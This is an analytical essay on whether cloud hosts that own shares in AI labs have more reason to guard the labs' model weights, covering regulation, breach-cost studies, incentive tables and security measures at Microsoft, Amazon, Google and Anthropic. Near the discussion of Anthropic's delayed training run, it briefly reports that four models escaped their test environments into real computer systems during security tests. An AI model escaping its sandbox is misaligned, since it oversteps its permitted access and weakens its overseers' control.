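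European law creates a different difficulty because it requires a model's provider to ensure adequate cybersecurity for "the physical infrastructure of the model", which a lab that rents its machines does not own. The lab can meet this duty only by getting its host to agree to terms. That could help in negotiations, since the lab can say that the law leaves it no choice. But the lab could also be penalized for a security failure it had no power to prevent. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, compared with $1 million per violation in California, which is a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

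Hosts have legal duties of their own under general cybersecurity law. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires large cloud companies to manage their security risks and to give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. These duties come from running a cloud service, and owning shares in a customer does not change them.

### Microsoft's own right to the weights

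Microsoft's position at OpenAI is the hardest to fit into this scheme. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's model weights, so when it runs a model in its own products, it is using the weights in its own right as well as storing them for a customer. It also decides which of its employees and programs can reach them, which in practice makes it a second custodian alongside OpenAI.

If a stolen OpenAI model appeared for sale, the copy could have come from OpenAI's own systems, from machines it rents from Microsoft or another cloud company, or from the machines on which Microsoft runs its licensed copy. If the files are identical, nothing in the stolen one shows where it came from. OpenAI could in principle make a tiny, harmless change to each copy before handing it over, so that a leaked file could be traced to its source. This would cost very little compared with the value of the model, and a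 host confident of its own security should welcome it. No public account of the licence mentions such marking.

The licence also changes what counts as theft. Under Karnofsky's reading of Anthropic's policy, a host's executives might count as insiders because they need authorised access to run the service. Habryka found this reading very strange. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's weights is quite explicit. If a Microsoft team used them for something the licence doesn't allow, OpenAI would have a contract dispute, and the public would probably hear of it only if one side sued.

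The laws on frontier models weren't written for companies that hold another developer's weights. California's law places its duties on whoever trained the model. European regulators can treat a company that modifies another's model as its provider, but only if the modification is very large, so running an unmodified copy doesn't qualify. A cloud company can therefore hold the complete weights without these laws requiring it to explain how it secures them.

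Microsoft obtained its licence as part of the same partnership in which it invested, so critics can reasonably count the licence against the investment. But Microsoft has the weights because of the licence, not the shares. If it sold all its shares, it would presumably keep the weights until the licence ends in 2032. Now that Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, OpenAI could also sell a similar one to a company with no stake in it, which would make it even harder to tell whose copy had leaked.

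### Would it be clearer without the stakes?

The main reply to the critics is that fault can be just as hard to assign between companies with no known ownership tie, as the breaches at Modal and Fireworks showed. Shared responsibility is enough to cause this confusion. Removing the stakes would not change the divided work, the secret contracts or the liability caps.

Ownership may even lead to more disclosure. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's dependence on its hosts comes from the prospectus it had to write to sell shares. Now that Anthropic is listed, it must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted this rule in 2023. It covers systems that a company owns or uses, so a theft from Amazon's data centre could oblige both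 Amazon and Anthropic to report.

If Amazon had no stake in Anthropic, it might conclude that the theft of one customer's file wasn't material to a company of its size. Because it does have a stake, it also has to consider the fall in the value of its shares. That loss could equal a large part of a quarter's profit, which makes it harder for Amazon's lawyers to decide that investors needn't know. If Amazon stayed silent and sold Anthropic shares while it alone knew that the weights had been stolen, it would probably be breaking insider trading law.

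These rules help investors more than anyone trying to assign blame. A company has to describe what happened and how it is likely to affect the business, but it can leave out technical details that would impede its response. The US Attorney General can also delay the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety, a risk that is quite likely to arise when a frontier model is stolen. Anthropic could comply fully by announcing that somebody had copied its weights from a cloud environment. Investors would know that they had lost money, but a court might still need years to find out whether a lab employee had left a key exposed or a host's technician had opened the server.

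## The view that a stake is too small to matter, and what a theft would cost the host

A sceptic can argue that owning part of a lab changes a cloud company's behaviour very little, although supporters and critics of the equity stakes both assume otherwise. A host already wants to keep a lab's weights safe, because a theft from its data centres would alarm its other customers, and its loss on the lab's shares may be small compared with the damage to its cloud business. The sceptic can add that the worst harm from a stolen model would fall on people who own no part of either company, and that a stake of any size gives the host no reason to take that harm into account.

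The size of the cloud companies seems to support the view that a stake is too small to matter. On 16 November 2026, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Amazon's share price fell 3.3% and Alphabet's 4.1% in a sell-off of AI and chip stocks, Asianet Newsable reported. Amazon lost about $95 billion of market value that day. In the worked example, a theft that cost Anthropic's owners $100 billion cost a host with a 14.7% stake $14.7 billion, less than a sixth of Amazon's loss that day.

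But a loss that is small for Amazon can still be large compared with the cost of preventing it, so the sceptic needs a different comparison. In the earlier formula, the host counts its share *s* of the owners' loss *L*, plus its other losses *H*. The stake adds little to the host's incentive if *L* is far below $100 billion, or if *H* is so large that the host would be very careful anyway.

### What breaches and thefts have cost shareholders

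No theft from a frontier lab has been confirmed, so any estimate of *L* has to come from other companies. Economists usually measure this kind of damage with an event study. They calculate how a company's share price would have moved around the day of the news if it had followed the market, and attribute any difference from the actual movement to the news.

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary hacking. NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018) summarises Kamiya and colleagues' study of 188 attacks on listed companies between 2005 and 2014. When the attackers got personal data such as bank details, the company lost an average of 1.12% of its market value, or $607 million.

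*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, an unreviewed preprint by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, covers 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Share prices fell by 0.89% on average, which was too little to distinguish from chance after allowing for the way such companies' shares move together and swing more widely around an attack. The average fall after data breaches was larger, at about 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. The median loss from a breach was $105 million, so a few very large losses account for most of that average.

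Stolen trade secrets are a closer comparison with stolen weights than stolen customer bank details are, because a rival can use them to compete with the victim. Searle and Vivian (2021), in *Surprisingly Small*, examined 103 thefts from listed companies that led to US federal criminal cases between 1996 and 2020. On average, the victims' share prices moved by about half a percent or less in every period tested, and in some periods they rose. The paper suggests that large firms have come to treat such thefts as a routine cost of business. It also cites Odlyzko's argument that cyberattacks do far less damage than natural disasters or military action.

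This near-zero average is weak evidence about AI labs, because most of the stolen secrets were worth very little compared with the companies that owned them. Their typical value was about $2.7 million, and the victims included General Electric, DuPont and Microsoft. By contrast, the weights of a lab's best model are a large part of what the lab has to sell. When the secret was in the most valuable third, worth $12 million or more, the victim's share price fell by about 2.4%. When a company was among the accused, the victim's share price fell by 6% to 7%, which Searle and Vivian attribute to a company's ability to use a stolen secret straight away. But there were only seven such cases, so one very large fall could account for much of the average.

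American Superconductor (AMSC), which made control software for wind turbines, was probably one of the seven. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel had contracted to buy more than $800 million of products and services from AMSC. In March 2011 Sinovel persuaded an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary to copy the software's source code, and used the code instead of paying AMSC. AMSC lost more than $1 billion in shareholder equity and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. The court put AMSC's losses above $550 million. Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of those losses, and the court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the maximum.

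AMSC suffered so badly partly because the thief was also a large customer. If a foreign intelligence service that had never bought anything from Anthropic stole the weights, Anthropic would not lose a customer. A company with a very large bill for Claude could save money by running a stolen copy, though it would need many machines and would risk prosecution.

At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion on the shares then outstanding, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). A fall of 1.3%, the average for a data breach, would cost its owners about $17 billion, and a fall of 7% would cost them about $89 billion. The $100 billion loss in the worked example is about 8% of Anthropic's value, slightly more than the worst group average that Searle and Vivian found. That is plausible for a serious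 theft but much too high for an average one.

The studies could also understate the damage. They measure share prices over a few days, but a competitor may need years to turn a stolen design into sales. They leave out thefts that the victim did not disclose or never discovered.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

A stolen model will soon be out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with an index that combines scores from many tests. It had earlier estimated a gap of three months. On the May estimate, a thief who copied a lab's best model on the day of its release would have about four months before he could download something as good for free.

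Four months of lost sales would be far less than $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. At that rate it sells about $23 billion in four months. Even if a thief took every customer for that long, the lost sales would be less than 2% of Anthropic's market value, and Anthropic would save some of the cost of running the model. A real thief would take far fewer customers, because most businesses would not send their work to a criminal's servers.

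Anthropic's growth makes it hard to say what a four-month lead is worth. Its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion, while free models were never far behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) reported that two recent open models could do many of the coding tasks that had driven this growth. Customers may be paying for the lead itself, in which case a theft could destroy something very valuable. They may also be paying for reliable service, support and a supplier they can hold to a contract, none of which comes with a copy of the weights.

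To cost tens of billions of dollars, a theft would probably have to damage Anthropic for longer than one model's lead lasts. An intruder who stayed hidden could copy each new model as the lab finished it. An unreleased model would also be worth more to a thief than one already on sale, because its whole commercial life is still ahead. If a competitor stole it and launched first, the lab might never get the lead it had paid for.

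Stolen training methods may stay useful even longer than stolen weights. The storage that holds the weights could also hold training code and notes on what worked, and a competitor could apply those to every model it built afterwards. If investors concluded that Anthropic's rivals would always be a month or two closer behind, they would lower their forecasts of its profits for many years. Nobody has published an estimate of that loss.

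If somebody stole a single released model and kept it private, the owners would therefore probably lose 1% or 2% of the lab's value, and possibly nothing if nobody found out. If a capable competitor stole unreleased models and methods, the owners could lose the $100 billion in the example, or more.

### What the host loses apart from its shares

*H*, the host's other losses, includes any payments the host would lose from the lab. A theft would not cancel Anthropic's existing commitment to Amazon or quickly leave Anthropic unable to pay. The National reported that the listing and private placement raised $107.3 billion, which is well above the computing payments due over the next 12 months.

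Future orders are less safe, because Anthropic could sign its next contract with another company if it blamed Amazon for a theft. If that contract were as large as the current $110 billion one and had a 10% profit margin, losing it would cost Amazon $11 billion in profit.

Other customers might also leave or buy less. In the study that NBER summarised, large companies' sales growth fell by 3.4 percentage points after an attack, and retailers' by 5.4. Microsoft's Azure cloud business sells more than $100 billion a year. If a theft took 3.4 points off one year's growth and Azure never made up the difference, Microsoft would lose about $3.4 billion in sales each year. If it earns 30 cents of profit per dollar of sales, it would lose about $1 billion in profit a year, or $10 billion over a decade.

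This estimate is very rough. A shopper can change stores in a day, but a business may need years to move its systems to another cloud. On the other hand, security is part of what a cloud customer pays for. Stulz explains in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* that customers buy less when an attack teaches them that the risk is higher than they thought. They would learn a great deal about the host's security if one cloud customer broke through the software that separates it from the others, and almost nothing if an Anthropic researcher sold her password. *H* is therefore highest for failures in the parts of the system that the host controls.

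Stulz also found that a company's share price fell by 6 percentage points more after an attack if there was no evidence that its board paid attention to risk. A host that neglected security could therefore expect a larger fall in its share price than a host that had taken visible care.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have their own models to protect, and Microsoft runs OpenAI's models under licence. If a flaw in Google's server software let an intruder reach Claude's weights, it might expose Gemini's too, so Google would pay to fix such flaws even if it owned no part of Anthropic. A stake could matter more for protections that serve only one customer, such as a separate building for Anthropic's machines.

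On these estimates, *H* is around $10 billion, though it could be much higher or lower. Under the earlier assumptions about the cost of security, a host with no shares would then spend about $124 million on it, and the chance of a theft would be 2.2%. If the owners' loss were $100 billion, a host with a 14.7% stake would spend about $251 million, and the chance would be 1.4%. The table shows results for other estimates of the owners' loss, based on Anthropic's value of $1.27 trillion, with *H* and the stake unchanged.

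| Fall in Anthropic's value | Loss on the stake | Security effort | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (host owns no shares) | $0 | $124 million | 2.2% |
| 1.3%, the average after a data breach | $2.4 billion | $149 million | 2.0% |
| 2.4%, the average for valuable trade secrets | $4.5 billion | $169 million | 1.9% |
| 7%, close to the average when a company is the thief | $13.1 billion | $240 million | 1.5% |
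| 50%, an invented collapse | $93 billion | $619 million | 0.7% |

The sceptic has a good case if a theft would resemble an ordinary data breach, since the stake would then add only $25 million of effort. If the thief is a company that can use the model, the stake nearly doubles the effort. The result also depends on *H*. If *H* is $50 billion, a host with no shares would already spend $400 million, and a 14.7% stake would add only $69 million even if the owners lost $100 billion. *H* may be that high for Google, which would lose a leading model of its own if the same weakness exposed Gemini.

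### When a host gains from a lab's loss

The analysis so far has assumed that no one gains what the lab loses. But if Anthropic's customers move to a competitor, the competitor gains, and the host may own part or all of that competitor. Google sells Gemini, and Amazon and Microsoft sell their own models and hold shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google's position is the simplest. Let *d* be the fraction of the Anthropic owners' loss that becomes a gain for Google's own models. Google's net loss from its shares and its models together is

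(*s* − *d*)*L*

With a stake of 13.7%, Google comes out ahead once its models capture more than 13.7% of what Anthropic's owners lose.

The next table compares two invented cases. In the first, customers lose confidence in Anthropic alone. Anthropic loses $100 billion in value, while OpenAI gains $30 billion and Google's models gain $20 billion. In the second, a thief sells cheap access to the stolen model and forces every lab to cut its prices. Anthropic again loses $100 billion, but OpenAI loses $60 billion and Google's models lose $30 billion. The figures assume that Amazon pays all the money it has promised OpenAI and so owns nearly 6% of it, and that Microsoft owns 2% of Anthropic, since its actual holding isn't public. They leave out *H*, as well as Amazon's and Microsoft's own models.

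| Host | Customers leave Anthropic alone | Thief undercuts every lab |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | loses $12.9 billion | loses $18.2 billion |
| Google | gains $6.3 billion | loses $43.7 billion |
| Microsoft | gains $5.2 billion | loses $16.4 billion |

Amazon loses in both cases because its stake in Anthropic is much larger than its possible stake in OpenAI. Microsoft's result depends on which lab is the victim. It rents machines to Anthropic but owns far more of OpenAI, so it could profit from a theft at Anthropic. If OpenAI were the victim, Microsoft would lose 24 cents of each dollar of value OpenAI lost. Even if all of that value went to Anthropic, Microsoft would recover less than five cents per dollar, because it owns less than 5% of Anthropic.

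Google's gain in the first case comes from selling Gemini, so it would make that gain even if it owned no Anthropic shares. The stake makes a theft less attractive to Google. Suppose Google also expected to lose $10 billion through *H*. With its shares, it would have $3.7 billion at risk overall and would spend about $36 million on security. Without them, it would expect to profit from the theft, and under the formula it would spend nothing. Microsoft's gain comes from its OpenAI shares, so its equity in one lab weakens its reason to protect the other.

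The first case is most likely when Anthropic itself is at fault, for example by leaving an access key exposed. If a thief got in through Google's data centre, customers who left Anthropic would have little reason to trust Google with their data. A host's rival products therefore gain least from the thefts it is best placed to prevent. They could gain more if nobody could establish whose safeguards had failed, since customers might then blame the lab.

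The second case looks more like what a thief who wanted money would do. Publishing the weights for anyone to download would have much the same effect, and the hosts' other holdings would add to their losses. If a foreign intelligence service kept the model for its own use, customers would have no reason to move, so the hosts would have little loss for other holdings to offset.

### Harm to people who own nothing

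The table counts only losses to the companies' owners, even in the worst commercial case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and how groups linked to governments use it to help with cyberattacks. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A thief who holds the weights can strip out such safeguards.

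The owners of the lab and the host would pay for almost none of the harm a theft caused to others. A hospital that shut down after an attack would struggle to prove that either company's carelessness had caused it. A government whose rival had gained a better tool for espionage would have nobody to seek compensation from. And if a catastrophe cost more than the companies were worth, their shareholders could lose no more than the value of their shares.

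A merger would still leave spending on security too low. Suppose Amazon bought all of Anthropic, so that one company counted the full $100 billion owners' loss and the $10 billion of other losses. It would spend about $642 million on security. If a theft did $1 trillion of total harm, the best amount for society would be $2.1 billion, more than three times as much. Outsiders would bear $890 billion of that harm, and their expected loss would be about $6 billion, compared with $2 billion if the company spent the $2.1 billion.

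A stake that has only a minor influence on the host can still do the public a good deal of good. In the data-breach row of the first table, the stake adds only $25 million of security spending and lowers the chance of a theft by a little over 0.2 percentage points. If a theft caused $1 trillion of total harm, that reduction would be worth about $2.3 billion. The benefit depends on extra spending lowering the risk as easily as the example assumes.

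A stake gives the host less incentive to guard against a thief whose use of the model does not hurt the lab's sales. Anthropic's shares would fall at once if a competitor sold cheap access to Claude. But if an intelligence service used a stolen copy to find weaknesses in power grids, the shares might not move until somebody discovered the theft, and perhaps not much then. An investing host therefore has more reason to fear the competitor, even though the intelligence service could do much more harm to the public.

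The danger from a stolen model also fades as free models catch up, but not necessarily as fast as its commercial value. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that free models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, while its May estimate for capabilities in general was four months. A stolen model could therefore still give an attacker an advantage after free models had caught up with it at most of the work customers pay for.

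## What hosts that own stakes have done about security

If owning part of a lab makes a cloud company more careful, it should protect that lab's weights better than a host without shares does, and better than it protects its ordinary customers. It should also do more as its stake grows. Critics of the stakes would expect labs with large investors to get weak security terms and vague explanations after a breach. Those who doubt that ownership matters would expect a host to improve its security when an embarrassing breach threatens the rest of its business, whether or not it owns a stake.

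### Two intrusions at Microsoft

Microsoft has the longest record because it first invested in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023 it announced a new investment that brought its total commitment to about $13 billion. That May, hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading email that Microsoft stored for its customers.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major hacks, examined the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the US commerce secretary.

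The hackers had one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a digital token signed with a secret key, and other services accept the token because of the signature. Anyone holding the key can forge tokens for the accounts it covers. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let tokens signed with it open business and government mailboxes too.

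Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process led to a major outage. Facility managers face the same conflict between avoiding outages and improving security on a larger scale. Customers complain about an outage the same day, but an old key causes no visible trouble until somebody steals it.

Staff at the US State Department noticed the theft before Microsoft did, after spotting odd activity in a log that Microsoft at the time provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft announced in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. It later found no evidence for this, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Nobody has established how the hackers got the key.

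The Board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It also found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Amazon and Google were among the companies it consulted. At the time of the intrusion, Microsoft had a very large stake in a lab but weaker controls than Amazon, which had no known stake in one. Amazon didn't announce its first investment in Anthropic until September 2023.

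A second group got into Microsoft in November 2023. According to Microsoft, hackers working for Russian intelligence tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. They then reached the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft noticed the breach in January 2024, and in March it said the hackers had used what they found to access some of its source code.

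Neither group is known to have reached OpenAI's weights, and the intrusions were into email systems, not training clusters. They are still relevant because both began with accounts and keys, which the host and the lab control jointly in a rented data centre. A lab that holds its own encryption keys is better protected against a forged login, but it still depends on the host's login system for much of its daily work.

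### What prompted the reforms

Microsoft announced its reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, a few months after the first intrusion. It expanded the programme in May 2024, a month after the Board's report, and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals.

| Date | Microsoft's position in OpenAI | Security at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Promises about $13 billion in total | No new security programme announced with the investment |
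| May–June 2023 | Main backer | Chinese hackers read customers' email |
| November 2023 | Main backer | Launches the Secure Future Initiative; Russian hackers get into company email |
| April–May 2024 | Main backer | Review Board reports; Microsoft ties executive pay to security |
| April 2025 | Main backer | Reports 34,000 engineers' worth of work on the initiative |
| October–November 2025 | Stake set at about 27% | Reports that 99.6% of staff accounts and devices use logins that resist phishing |

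The timing best fits the sceptic's view. Microsoft acted after two public failures and a harsh official report, and it didn't present the programme as a way to protect OpenAI. It could hardly have ignored the Board, since the US government is one of its largest customers.

Microsoft's security programme appears substantial. In April 2025 the company put the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. It reported that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and that 11 more had progressed significantly. It had also moved the signing of consumer login tokens into confidential virtual machines, which use the same kind of sealed hardware that can protect weights. These are Microsoft's own figures, and they mostly measure progress on its plans. They don't show how often an attacker would still succeed.

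The size of the programme also makes the effect of a stake hard for an outsider to see. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, which is a guess, the work cost about $6.2 billion. In the worked example with $10 billion of other losses, a 14.7% stake added $127 million to a host's security spending if a theft cost the lab's owners $100 billion. That would be about 2% of the cost of Microsoft's programme. An addition of that size could matter a great deal to OpenAI without showing up in anything Microsoft publishes about its overall security.

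### The warning about DeepSeek

One episode looks more like what supporters of the stakes would expect. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that, in autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed might be linked to the Chinese lab DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, and that Microsoft had told OpenAI. This would be distillation, and nobody claimed that the weights had leaked.

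The evidence for the episode is thin. Bloomberg relied on people it didn't name, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the account records that would let an outsider check the link to DeepSeek. OpenAI separately said it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, which makes the story more plausible but doesn't confirm Microsoft's part in it.

Even if the account is right, Microsoft's warning is hard to attribute to its stake in OpenAI. A stake might matter when a warning is awkward to give, but here the suspects were outsiders and Microsoft had no weakness of its own to admit. No public case shows Microsoft warning OpenAI about a flaw in Microsoft's own data centres.

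Microsoft also had conflicting interests. The day after Bloomberg's report, it added DeepSeek's R1 model to its Azure catalogue. Its stake in OpenAI might have led it to wait until it knew whether R1 had been trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but cloud companies want to offer the models their customers ask for.

Labs also do much of this work themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes new methods that the company presents as its own work. Early evidence suggests they cut the data that distillers harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. Anthropic explained that attackers often use networks of fraudulent accounts, which a lab can look for in its own records. When customers buy Claude through a cloud company, the host probably knows more than Anthropic about who is behind an account, so its help may matter more in those cases.

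### What Amazon and Google have built

Amazon's best-known protection against its own staff predates its stake. Since 2017 it has been moving its cloud to the Nitro System, which uses separate chips to divide each server among customers. Amazon says no employee can log in to a Nitro server or use the system to read a customer's memory. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine the claim. A lab worried about its host's technicians would want roughly this protection, but the claim doesn't cover someone who takes the hardware apart.

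Every customer who rents a Nitro machine gets that protection, so it isn't special treatment for Anthropic. Amazon probably built it because banks and governments care about the same risk. Anthropic benefited from the timing, since Amazon had paid for most of the work before it owned any shares in the company.

Amazon's Rainier campus, which it built for Anthropic and filled with hundreds of thousands of its own Trainium chips, is closer to a dedicated facility for one lab. This lowers the risk to Anthropic from other tenants. But Amazon has promoted Rainier for its speed and size, and a lab that wants hundreds of thousands of chips in one place would need a site like this even without any threat of theft.

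Amazon's resale service, Bedrock, gives the host more control. According to Amazon's documentation, the company copies each developer's model into accounts that the Bedrock team runs and the developer can't enter. This reassures Bedrock customers that Anthropic won't read their prompts, but it also means that Anthropic relies on Amazon to notice any tampering with the copy of Claude stored there.

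In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on its own AI chips (TPUs) inside protected hardware so that Google's staff can't read users' data. The system doesn't protect a lab's weights, but similar hardware could presumably keep Google's engineers away from a tenant's model. Google developed the system for its own products and doesn't seem to have announced a version for Claude.

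None of these companies has publicly said that it added a protection because it owns shares in Anthropic. They would have little reason to say so, since other customers might wonder whether their own protection was weaker. Their contracts with Anthropic could also contain stricter terms, such as a shorter list of approved technicians. But the strongest publicly known protections are ones the hosts sell to all customers.

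### Anthropic's delayed training run

The most expensive recent measure to protect weights came from a lab, Anthropic. It published its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Citing the prospectus's list of risks, NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company had delayed pre-training of a new frontier model to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Labs save copies of the weights during this stage, so a thief can steal a new model long before its release. To protect those copies, a lab needs its defences in place before the run begins.

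On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay mainly proposed laws to slow down and test frontier AI, but it also described one of Anthropic's first voluntary steps, a delay of at least six weeks in starting pre-training. The start moved from November to January, "primarily" to allow time to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. A forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), reproduces the passage.

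The two announcements almost certainly concern the same delay. According to the prospectus, as quoted in techtrenches.dev's critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training "for more than a month". That fits a delay of at least six weeks, and both accounts concern the company's next large model. If the run was due in November, Anthropic had by October only decided to start it later. NDTV wrote that Anthropic had "paused" training, which may have led some readers to think there were two delays. There may have been an earlier, separate delay, but no report describes one.

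The press account of the prospectus mentions only theft as a reason for the delay, while Amodei also cited alignment. He wrote that the delay did not follow any safety or security incident, or a credible concern that one had happened.

During security tests, four of Anthropic's models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV reported that the company then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Those pauses were meant to control what the models did, so they shouldn't be counted as measures against weight theft.

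No outsider can easily check the delay. techtrenches.dev notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The blog still reasonably accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because investors can sue over false statements in it.

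The news agency IANS quoted Amodei as writing that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that hadn't met its standards.

### Who paid for the delay

The cloud companies' contracts protected them from most of the direct cost. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, or about $1.3 billion every six weeks if spread evenly, whether or not it starts a training run on time. During a delay, Anthropic can use much of the rented capacity to serve customers.

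The main drawback is a later release of the next model, which would hurt Anthropic's owners financially. Anthropic sells nearly $8 billion in six weeks at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. If the new model would raise sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $800 million in sales. Amazon's 14.7% share of that would be about $115 million, before allowing for the costs Anthropic would save. The loss could be much higher if a competitor used the time to get ahead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

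Anthropic's share price doesn't show how costly investors thought the delay was. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its indexes at the close that day, and funds that track them had to buy the shares. As techtrenches.dev concedes, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft seem to have played no public part in the decision. Amodei presented it as Anthropic's own, and press reports mention no request or contribution from a host. This is roughly what one would expect from the case for ownership. In the worked example, cutting the risk of theft by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to all the owners combined, which could justify a delay that costs the lab $800 million. But a host with a 14.7% stake would get too little of that benefit to pay for the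 delay alone.

It is also evidence against the strongest form of the critics' view. Anthropic depends heavily on its hosts, but it could still make a sacrifice for security without asking any of them. Alone, it can change only its own schedule, code and staff.

### The restricted clusters

Amodei's essay also described computing clusters with very tight access, where Anthropic trains and runs its most sensitive models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company designed the clusters to make it harder for hackers to steal model weights and the technology behind them. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments.

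Anthropic hasn't explained publicly how the clusters work, but its earlier measures suggest some of the methods. Its ASL-3 safeguards, introduced in May 2025, required two people to approve access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because weights are large, the limit gives the lab's security staff time to notice a theft. At a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder would need 200 days to copy a two-terabyte model over the network. The limit would not stop a technician who copied the weights onto a portable drive, so the host also has to guard the building.

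The public accounts don't name the building's owner. Anthropic rents most of its computing, so a host probably supplied the machines and agreed to some of the restrictions. But Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on its own data centres in Texas and New York, built with Fluidstack, and some of the clusters could be there. If the clusters are in Amazon's or Google's buildings, they would be the best evidence so far that an investing host had accepted inconvenience for a lab's sake. Clusters in Anthropic's own buildings might instead show that the lab preferred not to rely on any host for its most valuable models.

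Much of the other work was on systems that Anthropic controls. Mathur reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and similar projects, and was moving more than 100 others. It was also replacing outside software with its own versions, which reduces the risk that someone tampers with a package before it reaches the lab. Amodei added that the number of issues was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, the hosts' code probably contains many such issues too, which Anthropic can't fix.

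### Hosts without stakes

Anthropic has placed some of its largest orders with companies not known to own a stake in it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus on its agreements with SpaceX's AI business, which commit up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity in December 2026, more than three times the monthly minimum it owes Amazon.

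SpaceX also develops a competing model, Grok, so it could gain from a theft that customers didn't blame on it. If Anthropic thought a host's owning its shares was an important protection, it should have been reluctant to put its models on SpaceX's computers. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts the total for computing contracts named in the prospectus at about $637 billion. SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda account for roughly a third of that. Anthropic evidently cared more about getting chips than about whether its hosts owned its shares, though it may keep its most valuable weights away from these companies' sites.

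Oracle, which rents computing to OpenAI and has no known stake in it, was also slow to explain a breach. In March 2025 a hacker offered to sell login records that he said came from Oracle's cloud. Oracle denied any breach. In April it told customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers, which it didn't count as part of its current cloud. Microsoft had taken about six months to correct its account of the stolen key. Critics can fairly complain about both companies, but Oracle had no known OpenAI shares to protect, so an ownership stake can't explain its guarded answers.

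Breach counts would be a poor measure of how careful hosts with and without stakes are, because the investing hosts are also among the largest and most attacked. Microsoft stores email for governments around the world, so it would attract foreign intelligence services even if it had no stake in OpenAI. Suppose capable hackers attack one host 100 times a year, and each attack has a 1% chance of success. That host should expect one breach a year. A second host that faces five attacks a year, each with a 10% chance of success, should expect one breach every two years. The second host would have half as many breaches even though each attack on it is ten times as likely to succeed.

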